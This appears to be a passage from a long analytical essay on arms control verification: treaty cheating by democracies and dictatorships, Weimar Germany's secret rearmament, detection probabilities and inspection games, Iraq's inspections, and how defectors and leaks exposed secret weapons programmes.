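| Risk of starting a programme in a given year, personalist relative to others | 2.5 to 3.0 times | 2.4 to 3.2 times |

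The odds in the third row are adjusted for national wealth, military resources and the number of neighbouring states. But they count every year of a programme, so a slow, failing one such as Libya's, which lasted from 1970 to 2003, has a large influence. The last row counts only the start of each programme, so it is a better guide to the decision to seek the bomb. But it depends on only 17 starts on one list and 15 on the other, and four of the eight estimates behind it are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

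Seventeen starts in almost 8,000 country-years is about two per thousand, so even a threefold risk is less than 1 percent in any one year.

Way and Weeks estimated that the other dictatorships' odds of pursuing nuclear weapons were 1.5 to 1.9 times those of democracies, but chance could easily explain the difference. Party and military dictatorships also censor newspapers and lock up informants. If secrecy were the main reason dictatorships seek nuclear weapons, these regimes should have differed more clearly from democracies. The concentration of power in one person seems to matter more than secrecy.

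### From weapons programmes to broken treaties

Seeking a nuclear weapon breaks a treaty only if the state has promised not to. Singh and Way list 18 countries, besides the United States, that pursued the bomb. Nine, including Britain, France, Australia, India and Israel, began before governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Four others, Argentina, Brazil, Pakistan and South Africa, began later but had not joined. The remaining five, plus Syria and Yugoslavia, are the seven treaty members that Baker counts as having pursued nuclear weapons.

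All seven had authoritarian governments while their programmes were running. That is more direct evidence about cheating than the statistics on weapons programmes, but its strength depends on how many of the treaty's members were authoritarian. If half were, and every member were equally likely to cheat, the chance that all seven violators would be authoritarian would be less than 1 percent. If two-thirds were, which is plausible for the 1970s and 1980s, the chance would be about 6 percent. Many of the democracies also had American protection and so less need for a bomb. On the other hand, closed governments may have hidden some programmes that nobody has discovered.

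Way and Weeks also cite Steven Miller and Scott Sagan, who argue that democracies' commitments under the treaty last longer. So the difference between democracies and dictatorships may appear only after they join.

This evidence does not cover the Soviet violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, the largest known breach of an arms control treaty. Way and Weeks's analysis excludes countries once they have nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union acquired in 1949. Its later leaders were also not personal dictators, since they ruled through a party that had recently removed a leader from power.

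### A democracy that cheated

The Weimar Republic, Germany's parliamentary government after the First World War, had competing parties and a lively press. Its armed forces began evading the Treaty of Versailles almost at once.

In *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration*, the historian Ian Johnson traces much of this work to General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the army from 1920 to 1926. Seeckt wanted to move forbidden weapons production to Soviet Russia, out of reach of Allied inspectors. In 1921 the army set up a secret office to find German companies willing to work there, and in March 1922 it began investing in Soviet aircraft and poison gas factories.

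Most of the factories disappointed both sides, but the joint military bases did better. In 1925 the German army leased an airfield at Lipetsk, south-east of Moscow. Nearly 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and other staff lived there over the years, according to *Sowing the Wind*, Johnson's earlier article in War on the Rocks. The two armies also tested tanks near Kazan and gas at two other sites. German chemists travelled to one of the gas sites posing as employees of a fictitious Society for Agricultural Products.

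### Who knew, and who paid

The army paid for much of the work in Russia from "black funds" that it hid from the government. Johnson finds that civilian ministers exercised only sporadic oversight. But Tscheu (2026), in *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism*, concludes that the armed forces acted sometimes with the knowledge of successive cabinets and sometimes without it. In January 1923, for example, the defence minister, Otto Gessler, and Prussia's Social Democratic interior minister secretly agreed to coordinate irregular units on the eastern border. In 1925 the foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, told parliament that reports of secret arming were "ridiculous inventions", according to Time.

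An outline history by the German navy, in the Nuremberg trial transcript on PHDN (1945), dates the change in the government's role more precisely. At first the navy rearmed without telling the government or parliament. From 1928 it had the government's "tacit approval" but still deceived parliament. Much of the early naval work was therefore an unsanctioned violation, which later cabinets turned into a deliberate one.

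The navy's fund received at least $25 million from the sale of warships that the Allies had ordered Germany to scrap, plus nearly $5 million from other sources, according to CIA's *The Lohmann Affair*. In early 1923 the navy put Captain Walter Lohmann, a logistics officer, in charge of the fund. Lohmann picked its only auditor, who could not question what the money was for.

Lohmann spent some of the fund effectively. He subsidised a submarine design office in the Netherlands, arranged for one of its designs to be built in Spain, and bought an aircraft company to test military prototypes disguised as commercial planes. He also bought control of a bank to pass money to his projects. As the fund ran down, he tried to refill it through business ventures. One was meant to raise sunken ships by surrounding them with ice. Another sold bacon to the British, with the idea that its refrigerator ships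 could carry troops in wartime, and went bankrupt within about a year.

### Two exposures

The press exposed the work in Russia first. The owner of the aircraft company Junkers, which had lost heavily there, leaked details to members of parliament, and the *Manchester Guardian* published the story on 3 December 1926. On 16 December the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann told parliament about the army's dealings with Moscow. Members shouted "traitor", and the Nationalists walked out, according to Papers Past's *German Politics*.

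The story embarrassed Moscow as well, which gave the Communists a reason not to attack the government over it. *Secret Arming* (Hawera Star, 1926) reports that a Communist speaker denied the army had dealt with Russia at all. The chancellor, Wilhelm Marx, declined to answer Scheidemann's charges. His government lost a confidence vote the next day and resigned.

The vote did little to punish the treaty violation. The Spectator (1926) reported that Marx had already been negotiating to broaden his coalition, so the government was in difficulty before the speech. Marx soon returned to lead a more conservative cabinet. According to Tscheu, that cabinet began to bring the illegal rearmament under state control, and the next one, led by a Social Democrat, continued the work. The Allied inspectors withdrew in January 1927, although they wrote in their final report that Germany "had never had the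 intention of disarming". The base at Lipetsk grew considerably that year.

Lohmann's dealings came out on 8 and 9 August 1927, when Kurd Wenkel, a financial journalist at the *Berliner Tageblatt*, published a story he had heard from a former director of a film company. Lohmann had given the company more than $2.5 million, over twice its capital, and had told his superiors about only one of the five grants. But Wenkel thought the navy was trying to help the political right, and he mentioned the bank without realising that it could have led him to the secret weapons work.

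The government made sure nobody followed this lead. It put pressure on the newspaper, and Marx asked party leaders to keep quiet. Gessler and the head of the navy resigned, while Lohmann only had to retire on a reduced pension, because a trial might have revealed the treaty violations. A Communist member of parliament correctly mentioned the submarine in Spain, but he also alleged a capitalist plot against the Soviet Union, and serious German newspapers ignored him.

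Foreign newspapers missed the treaty violation. British and French officials either failed to notice it or, more likely according to the CIA article, chose to ignore it.

As a reform, the cabinet created a commission to supervise the armed forces' secret projects, with members including the finance minister and the head of the government's audit office. Secret spending then rose from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933. The same article describes the illegal work of those years as considerably larger than Lohmann's. This fits the article's own figures only if most of his nearly $30 million was not spent on weapons.

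### Why openness did not stop Germany

The republic also prosecuted people who revealed violations. German courts could convict journalists of treason for publishing military secrets, even when those secrets were treaty violations. In 1923 Germany's supreme court sentenced the journalist Walter Oehme to a year in prison for reports about recruitment and secret border defence. In 1931 it sentenced the editor Carl von Ossietzky and the journalist Walter Kreiser to eighteen months each for an article about illegal military aviation.

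Still, a German journalist risked far less than an informant in a dictatorship. Tscheu finds that the court convicted journalists of this kind of treason in only eleven cases, mostly against people with Communist ties. Parliament's amnesties often shortened the sentences. The Foreign Office tried to stop many prosecutions because trials made it look as if Germany had something to hide.

The free press and the opposition made detection more likely, as the theory predicts, but they did not make Germany comply, because most parties disliked the treaty more than they disliked breaking it. Paul Levi, a lawyer and Social Democratic politician, said in 1928 that nobody in his party's parliamentary group seriously opposed the illegal rearmament. Koch and colleagues' point that states are more likely to break agreements forced on them probably applies here.

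German voters might have reacted differently to breaches of a treaty their leaders had negotiated as equals. But the case shows that democratic accountability restrains a government only when enough of the public wants the agreement to last.

### Political change and the willingness to negotiate

A state's type of government may matter less for arms control than whether its politics are changing. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that governments are more likely to make them when domestic upheaval leaves a rival unsure what to expect.

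The effect of new doubts about a government depends on what its rival believed before. A rival that trusts the government to show restraint may see no need for a formal agreement. If it begins to doubt that restraint, it hedges by asking for an agreement with limited monitoring, such as an exchange of information. A rival that is nearly certain the government would cheat will not sign anything. If it becomes less certain, an agreement becomes worth the risk, but only with intensive monitoring.

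Suppose a closely monitored agreement is worth 8 to a state if its rival complies and –4 if the rival cheats. If the chance of cheating is 90 percent, the expected value is –2.8, so the state refuses. At 50 percent, the expected value is +2, so it accepts. Under loose monitoring, the agreement might be worth 10 if the rival complies, because inspections are themselves a burden, but –20 if the rival cheats. The expected value at 50 percent would then be –5, and the state would refuse.

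Vaynman thinks doubt made the INF Treaty possible. In September 1987, President Reagan's advisers disagreed over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to accept limits. Officials in Moscow studied Reagan's political troubles in memos. Katayev wrote one of them in late 1986 and admitted the Krasnoyarsk violation internally the same month.

This theory is about when governments sign agreements, and it does not predict who will break them. But it may be a reason to read the compliance record carefully. If closed rivals tend to sign during periods of political change, some of their agreements will outlive the conditions that made them attractive. Russia's decision to develop the 9M729 under different leadership may be an example.

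### The charge of habitual cheating

Some critics think authoritarian states routinely cheat. Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that the Soviet Union exploited America's habit of compliance and that Russia's record is little better. Trachtenberg expects any meaningful agreement with Russia or China to fail.

His main explanation, however, is that Moscow and Beijing want to overturn an international order that Washington wants to preserve. A democracy could have the same ambition, as Weimar Germany did when it tried to escape the Versailles settlement. An essay from the Hoover Institution likewise calls secret violations especially hard to monitor in closed societies, but its examples include Weimar and ancient Athens. Sparta limited Athens to 12 warships, but nine years later Athens joined Sparta's enemies and soon had 40.

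A habit of cheating also doesn't easily explain the Soviet record. Under Gorbachev, the same government destroyed its INF missiles in front of American inspectors while it continued to hide its biological weapons programme. Only the INF Treaty had inspectors, and it also removed American missiles that worried Moscow.

A closed system is therefore a reason to demand better monitoring, but only a modest reason to expect cheating. Personalist rule is a stronger reason to expect it, though the evidence comes from weapons programmes and not from treaty violations. If 8 percent of other capable states cheated and personalist dictatorships were two and a half to three times as likely to, 20 to 24 percent of them would cheat, which is within the broad range suggested by the historical base rate. An AI agreement that includes China would raise the question of whether its government is personalist.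 Way and Weeks classify it as personalist under Mao but not under Jiang Zemin.

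## What sets the odds of being caught

A government that hides a weapons programme has to escape notice in every year that the programme lasts. If the detection probability is p each year, and each year's luck is independent of the last, the chance that other states discover the programme within t years is

1 − (1 − p)^t

Here (1 − p)^t is the chance of escaping notice t times in a row.

| Detection probability per year | Found within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
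|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% | 36% | 67% | 89% |

Monitoring with only a 10 percent chance of detecting a programme in any one year will probably catch one that takes a decade. If the same government could finish in two years, it would escape about four times in five.

The formula overstates the chance of discovery over several years if some programmes are much better hidden than others. Suppose half of all programmes have a 20 percent chance of being detected each year and the other half are invisible to every method in use. The average chance in the first year is still 10 percent, but the chance of discovery within ten years is 45 percent instead of 65, because the invisible half is never found.

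### Warning in time

Monitoring gives timely warning if it reveals a violation early enough for other states to respond before the violator has the weapon. Suppose a weapon takes five years to build, and other governments need a year to agree on a response and carry it out. They then have to discover the programme within four years. If monitoring has a 10 percent chance of detecting the programme each year, the chance of discovering it in time is 34 percent. If the yearly chance is 20 percent, it is 59 percent. If the weapon takes only a year to build, discovery will come too late unless other governments can respond in less than a year.

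Baker explains that the IAEA inspects a site every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material there into a weapon. Critics think these intervals are out of date because modern plants enrich uranium much faster. They also argue that a bomb needs less material than the IAEA assumes, perhaps only half or an eighth as much.

How much warning other states get also depends on which part of the work they are looking for. The US National Academies' 2005 assessment, *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, compared the stages. A reactor that makes enough plutonium for about ten bombs a year gives off as much heat as a small city, which infrared satellites can detect. A centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for the same number of bombs needs about 10,000 square metres of floor space and 300 kilowatts of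 power, as many ordinary commercial buildings do. Finished weapons are even easier to hide, because a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of them and a few people could look after it.

Detecting production is the best hope of timely warning, but a state that already has bomb material can skip production. The National Academies thought Russia could probably hide enough material for several hundred weapons, possibly for decades. Russia's records could not rule this out, because accounts of old production are never exact. For example, if inspectors can estimate a stock of 100 tons only to within 2 tons, a state that leaves 0.4 tons out of its declaration has a 94 percent chance of escaping a statistical check. By the IAEA's measure, 0.4 tons of plutonium is enough for about 50 bombs.

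South Africa shows how much uncertainty can remain even when a government cooperates. It built six bombs, dismantled them, and gave the IAEA its production records and access to its staff. Inspectors could still account for its enriched uranium only to within about 25 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb.

### Why inspectors should be unpredictable

Inspectors can rarely visit every site, and a violator will try to work out where they won't go. Dresher analysed this as a game in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Ferguson and Melolidakis retell it in *On the Inspection Game*, with a customs inspector and a smuggler. The inspector can work on only some of the days in a given period. The smuggler has to make one trip, knows how many inspections there will be, and sees each one as it happens.

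A smuggler who knows the inspector's timetable always gets through. The inspector's best strategy is to inspect each day with a probability equal to the number of inspections left divided by the number of days left. With two inspections for ten days, that is 20 percent on the first day. On the second day, it is one in nine if the inspector has used an inspection and two in nine if not. The smuggler might wait in the hope that both inspections come early, but the inspector may have saved them. Averaged over both possibilities, the chance of capture is 20 percent whenever the smuggler acts.

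Random inspection therefore leaves a violator with nothing to gain from clever timing, and the same reasoning applies to choosing among sites. The remaining decision is whether to cheat at all. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a simple rule for it. Let d be the gain from cheating undetected and b the loss from being caught, both measured against compliance. Cheating has a negative expected value when the detection probability is greater than

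d ÷ (b + d)

If a state would lose four times as much by being caught as it would gain by cheating undetected, a detection probability above 20 percent is enough to deter it. If the loss and gain are equal, the probability has to be above 50 percent. This calculation covers a single decision and, unlike Coe and Vaynman's model, doesn't separate the penalty from the lost benefits of the agreement.

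Avenhaus applies similar reasoning to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger who cares only about money will buy a ticket if the chance of a check, multiplied by the fine, is at least the fare. But if everyone paid, checking tickets would waste money, so the inspectors would stop. Some passengers would then ride free again, so in the model there are always a few who don't pay.

An inspector can escape this cycle by committing in advance to how often it will inspect. In *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016), the inspector announces the random procedure but not the dates, and the other party complies as long as some inspections remain. An inspector with a fixed quota should therefore avoid using it up early. The commitment also has to be credible, which may be why it helps to write inspections into a treaty instead of leaving them to each year's politics.

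An agency that watches several states also has to divide its effort. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* considers two states and finds that the best division depends on how quickly the chance of finding a violation rises with effort. Suppose a full team would find a violation 60 percent of the time and half a team only 10 percent. Sending the full team to one state at random gives each a 30 percent chance of being caught, compared with 10 percent if the team is split. If half a team would succeed 45 percent of the time, splitting it is better.

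Random sampling can be very effective inside a declared site. If an operator has secretly emptied 10 of 100 containers, checking 20 at random will find at least one of them about 90 percent of the time. Baker reports that the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detection for the most sensitive material. But if the violation is at a site missing from the inspectors' list, sampling from the list won't find it. The IAEA has no comprehensive process of its own for finding such sites, and relies mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies.

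### Why states accept so little monitoring

Governments could raise the odds of detection by letting inspectors go anywhere, but they usually refuse because inspectors may also expose secrets. Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency–security trade-off. In their model, monitoring must not reveal so much about one state that the other would rather attack than keep the deal.

The ceiling on inspections depends on what each state could get by abandoning the agreement. Suppose everything in dispute is worth 20, and the inspected state could expect 8 from expelling the inspectors and arming openly. The deal then fails if inspections raise the other state's expected gain from attacking above about 12, because keeping the agreement can no longer leave both states better off. If inspections reach that point before they are good enough to deter cheating, no level of inspection will work.

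In the summer of 1967, the United States staged inspections of its own weapons plants to test how much inspectors would learn. In the exercise, called Field Test 34, inspection teams monitored the dismantling of nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Project Cloud Gap* (1967) records that officials spent about 28 working months identifying the classified information the teams had been exposed to. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, the final report concluded that such inspections would reveal many secrets of weapon design "even at the lowest level of intrusion".

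Better methods can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s Washington proposed letting INF Treaty inspectors visit any missile-related site at any time. Moscow refused, and American officials later realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. The two governments settled for closer monitoring of fewer places, with a sensor at a missile factory's exit that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Both knew this left room for some cheating.

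A neutral inspectorate could also help if it reported only whether a state was complying. Coe and Vaynman point out that this works only if both sides trust the inspectorate to keep everything else secret. In Iraq, American intelligence agencies destroyed that trust.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA safeguards. Foreign governments had suspected its intentions since the late 1970s, and Israel bombed its Osiraq research reactor in 1981. During the 1980s Iraq built a large secret nuclear programme, which included equipment for enriching uranium with electromagnets.

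Inspectors kept checking only the material Iraq had declared, and Allison and Herzog (2025) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that safeguards largely missed the country's nuclear weapons programme.

American intelligence did better, but not well enough to know how close Iraq was to a bomb. The National Academies count Iraq as a success because the United States saw the programme growing and identified key facilities, which were bombed during the 1991 Gulf War. Coe and Vaynman count it as a failure because Iraq had hidden the programme's extent and progress. Both descriptions are accurate. After the war, inspectors found a larger programme than expected, although it had not yet produced a weapon or a significant amount of bomb material.

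Iraq's programme was exposed because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, so we can infer little from the case about what monitoring alone would have achieved. We also cannot infer the annual odds of detection. A programme with a 10 percent chance of being detected each year would still survive ten years about 35 percent of the time, so lasting a decade does not prove that monitoring was hopeless.

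### Iraq and the inspectors, 1991–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and kept economic sanctions in place until inspectors could confirm that it had. A new special commission, UNSCOM, carried out the inspections alongside the IAEA. Saddam Hussein's government dismantled much of what it had, but for years it hid parts of the nuclear programme and most of the biological one. Inspectors learned about these only after Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected in 1995.

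By 1996 Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes, according to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion. But Iraq had kept its experts, and Saddam planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. Long-term monitoring is supposed to handle this situation, in which a state is complying in one sense but is still a serious risk.

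Iraq kept obstructing inspectors anyway. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam's fear of a coup, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz. The United States was encouraging coups and uprisings at the time. The CIA had placed its own people in inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters.

The sites in Iraq that inspectors most needed to see were also the most dangerous for Saddam to open. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them, and a visit could reveal how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, also ran his personal security. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these.

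That pattern doesn't settle the question by itself, because an office that did both jobs would have been worth protecting for either reason, and Iraq had plenty to hide until the mid-1990s. Captured recordings are better evidence, because in them Saddam and senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. The obstruction also continued after Iraq had stopped the forbidden work, when hiding weapons could no longer explain much of it.

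American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof of guilt, though some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might also be obstructing inspectors because he feared for his safety. UNSCOM's inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and UN inspectors did not return until November 2002. By then American intelligence analysts had concluded that Iraq was still pursuing these weapons. They had little direct evidence, which they attributed to Iraq's skill at concealment.

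Finding nothing is reassuring only if a search would probably have found something. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Iraq has a secret programme. If monitoring would miss such a programme 90 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the estimate only to 57 percent. If it would miss the programme 10 percent of the time, the estimate falls to 13 percent. Because Saddam kept monitoring weak, his actual disarmament did little to convince Washington, and the United States invaded in March 2003.

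Some scholars argue that no inspections could have proved that Iraq had stopped its banned weapons programs. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group later did so at modest cost, even during an insurgency. A thorough search was therefore physically possible, but the group could search freely only because an invasion had already removed Saddam, the outcome he had been trying to prevent.

Coe and Vaynman also conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off, because Iraq could have accepted any inspection and proved its compliance. That conclusion holds only if Washington was willing to live with a disarmed Saddam. Washington was also trying to overthrow him, so he had reason to doubt that full cooperation would make him safe.

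### How good are the estimates?

No one has measured how often secret weapons programmes are detected, since nobody can count the ones that stayed hidden.

Allison and Herzog assume one covert attempt to build nuclear weapons every 20 years, or 0.05 a year, across all countries. They give two main reasons. First, about ten advanced non-nuclear states know how to produce bomb material, and if each had a 0.5 percent chance of starting a secret programme in a given year, the combined rate would be 0.05 a year. Second, four programmes were uncovered between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Leaving out the two that began before 1991 lowers the rate from more than 0.1 a year to about 0.06.

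The agreement between the two figures is weak evidence, because the 0.5 percent is a guess and the count is based on two cases.

Allison and Herzog also cite a detection rate of about 90 percent, which is the IAEA's target for detecting a state's diversion of a significant amount of declared material. They take it to imply that monitoring would miss about 10 percent of undeclared enrichment, but Iraq showed how different detecting diversion and finding undeclared enrichment can be. With one attempt every 20 years, a 90 percent detection rate would miss one programme every 200 years on average, and a 50 percent rate would miss one every 40 years. There is too little historical evidence to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

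Allison and Herzog then model what happens if technology makes concealment easier. They combine the assumed rate of attempts with a detection probability that falls as tools such as 3D printing and AI improve faster than monitoring does. In the scenario with the slowest AI progress, the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years is 16 percent. In the fastest, it is 33 percent, or 76 percent if easier concealment also leads more states to try. But with the model's starting values, detection today is almost certain. Nearly all the risk in the slowest scenario comes after the sixth year, when concealment overtakes detection, so the result depends mostly on how fast concealment is assumed to improve relative to detection. Allison and Herzog describe the model as a way to structure analysis, not a prediction.

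The National Academies were more confident in 2005, judging that a secret nuclear programme would very probably not escape early detection. They reviewed American intelligence on programmes from the Soviet Union's to Libya's and found that, in every known case, Washington had learned of the effort fairly early and well before there was a bomb. This finding concerned noticing a programme, which is easier than predicting when it will succeed. American analysts identified China's enrichment plant two years before the country's first nuclear test in 1964, but thought the plant was three years from operating. India's 1974 test came as a surprise, although Washington had suspected the programme for years.

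The assessment also predates the discovery of Syria's reactor, which Israel destroyed in 2007 when it was nearly complete. The reactor had never run, so it had not given off the heat that the National Academies expected satellites to detect.

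## How defectors, accidents and exiles exposed secret programmes

Photographs of the reactor's interior showed Israel what Syria was building. Israel's intelligence service reportedly copied them from a Syrian official's computer in early 2007. Insiders, accidents and thefts have exposed many other secret programmes before inspectors played any part.

### The accident at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Anthrax mainly infects livestock, but it often kills people who inhale it. Maintenance workers had failed to replace a vent filter, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified documents. At least 66 people died in the next six weeks.

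Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Police shot stray dogs, posters warned people not to eat uninspected meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. The KGB probably knew the meat explanation was false. According to NWA Online's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*, a retired counterintelligence officer said in a 1992 documentary that telephone intercepts at the laboratory had revealed the missing filter.

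The first report abroad came in October 1979, from a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with links to Soviet emigres. It gave no details and put the deaths in the thousands. American analysts then went back to their satellite images and intercepts from that spring and found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the defence minister, Ustinov. They had not known where to look until the rumour appeared.

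The deaths had continued for nearly two months, so the analysts supposed that the first victims had inhaled spores and the later ones had eaten infected meat. The CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to examine the evidence, and he was sceptical. The reports came mostly second-hand from Soviet doctors and contained no sign of intestinal anthrax. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988 Soviet physicians presented their version in the United States, attributing 79 cases to eating meat and 17 to skin contact. Meselson called their account plausible, and told a Senate hearing the next year that the evidence supported it.

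Meselson changed his mind after visiting Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. President Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, had by then blamed the military. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how the team tested the two explanations. They began with a list of 68 dead, which officials had compiled from KGB records to compensate families. They checked it against gravestones, autopsy notes and interviews with relatives, then mapped where 66 patients had probably been in the daytime during the week of 2 April.

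Fifty-seven of the 66 mapped cases were in a strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19. Five of the 57 people lived and worked outside the strip but had attended military reserve classes that began on 2 April at a base inside it. The wind blew along the strip that day, but not again before the first illness on 4 April. Livestock also died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Bad meat could not easily explain why the cases and livestock deaths lay along the path of the wind.

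The analysts had therefore been right about the leak but wrong to blame meat for the late deaths. Older studies had already found that people can fall ill weeks after inhaling anthrax spores, which explained those deaths.

The two sides still disagreed about how much anthrax had escaped. Meselson and colleagues estimated between a few milligrams and a gram, an amount defensive research could explain. American weapons experts thought it must have been pounds, which would point to production. In 1998 a Russian general still denied that the laboratory was responsible, and said his computer analysis suggested sabotage by someone who wanted to discredit it.

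The accident made other governments suspicious within a year, but the scientific proof took fifteen.

### Two Soviet defectors

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. British intelligence checked his identity and flew him to England a few hours later, according to *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas 2006). Pasechnik described how large the supposedly civilian Biopreparat network was and how its scientists were engineering new pathogens.

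*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses Soviet documents to trace Moscow's reaction. Officials realised that Pasechnik could expose them, and in December 1989 they decided to keep blaming the Sverdlovsk outbreak on natural causes. The next month the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with Washington. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict every earlier Soviet denial, and the Foreign Ministry withdrew the idea.

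The American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest in May 1990. In August the Soviet foreign minister, Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." After long negotiations, British and American experts visited some of the sites in January 1991. The visits deepened their suspicions but produced no admission.

Western governments were also slow to use the information they had. President Bush did not raise Pasechnik's information when he met Gorbachev in December 1989, and the British press first named Pasechnik in The Spectator (1993). Coe and Vaynman cite work by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson on why governments hesitate to disclose evidence of cheating. Disclosure can make later cheating harder to detect and weaken other states' reasons to comply.

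Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, defected to the United States in 1992. He had been a deputy director of Biopreparat, so he had seen more of the system than the head of one institute. In *Biohazard*, he writes that the Soviet Union stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. The public has to take much of this on trust, but physical evidence supports some of it. In 1995 an American team visited his former plant at Stepnogorsk, in newly independent Kazakhstan. The plant could have made an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. Wampler and Blanton conclude that the Reagan administration's accusations, which many scientists had doubted, understated the programme.

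Defectors can usually describe only what their jobs let them see, and both men came from the civilian side of the programme. Zilinskas wrote in 2006 that nobody from the Defence Ministry had yet spoken truthfully about the ministry's part, which was larger.

### Hussein Kamel

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons industries before he fled to Jordan in August 1995. UN inspectors had already traced Iraq's imports of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient used to culture bacteria, and Iraq could not account for much of it. This forced Iraq to admit in July that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin, but it denied putting them into weapons.

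After Kamel defected, Iraq gave up more than half a million pages of documents, which it accused him of hiding on his chicken farm. It admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. It also admitted that after invading Kuwait it had begun a crash effort to make a nuclear weapon from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards.

Much of this information came from the Iraqi government, which had to assume that Kamel would tell the inspectors everything. A defection can therefore expose more than the defector reveals, because the government no longer knows which lies inspectors will still believe.

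Kamel also told the inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of Iraq's banned weapons. American officials later cited his defection as proof of Iraqi deceit and said much less about this part of his account, which turned out to be largely correct.

### The exiles and Natanz

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told reporters in Washington about two secret nuclear sites. The plant at Arak was for making heavy water, which some reactors use. At Natanz, the group said, Iran was building a plant to make reactor fuel. That December, independent analysts concluded from satellite images that Natanz was for enriching uranium.

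The group said its information came from supporters inside Iran. Journalists have since reported that Israeli intelligence supplied at least some of it, and American officials have said they were already watching the site. These accounts could all be partly true, and no public evidence settles the matter. If Israel was the source, this is a case of foreign intelligence, but the exiles would still have mattered because their announcement made it much harder for governments and the IAEA to ignore the site.

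The disclosure did not by itself prove a violation, because the rules Iran then followed did not require it to give the IAEA the design of a new plant until about six months before nuclear material arrived. In 2003, IAEA inspectors established a breach: Iran had imported uranium from China in 1991 and used it in experiments without reporting the import or the experiments.

### A ship and a set of photographs

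In October 2003 the United States and its allies diverted the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, to an Italian port. Officials there found thousands of parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The parts came from a smuggling network run by A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment work. American and British intelligence had penetrated the network, and Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who was part of it, later said he had helped the CIA.

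Libya had approached Britain about giving up its weapons programmes in March 2003, before the seizure. But the seizure showed the Libyans how much their counterparts knew. In December Libya publicly renounced the programmes and let foreign experts remove the equipment.

Syria's reactor was harder to identify. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images, but Syria had hidden the reactor's shape behind false walls and a false roof. The photographs from inside showed that it closely resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Israel shared them with Washington in the spring of 2007 and bombed the site on 6 September. IAEA inspectors first reached it in June 2008, after Syria had cleared the ruins, but they still found particles of processed uranium that Syria had not declared.

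### How often inspectors came first

The start dates in this table are approximate, and foreign governments often suspected a programme before it was exposed. The start date for Iraq's biological programme comes from Iraq's own account.

| Programme | Start | Exposure | Years hidden | What broke the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons (Biopreparat) | 1973 | 1989 | 16 | Pasechnik's defection, ten years after the accident at Sverdlovsk |
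| Iraq, biological weapons | 1974 | 1995 | 21 | Inspectors' tracing of imports, then Kamel's defection |
| Iraq, secret uranium enrichment | about 1982 | 1991 | 9 | Defeat in war, then a defector and inspectors |
| Iran, uranium enrichment | 1985 | 2002 | 17 | The exiles' announcement |
| North Korea, undeclared plutonium | 1989 | 1992 | 3 | IAEA samples |
| Libya, centrifuges | 1995 | 2003 | 8 | Penetration of the Khan network |
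| Syria, reactor | about 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Stolen photographs |

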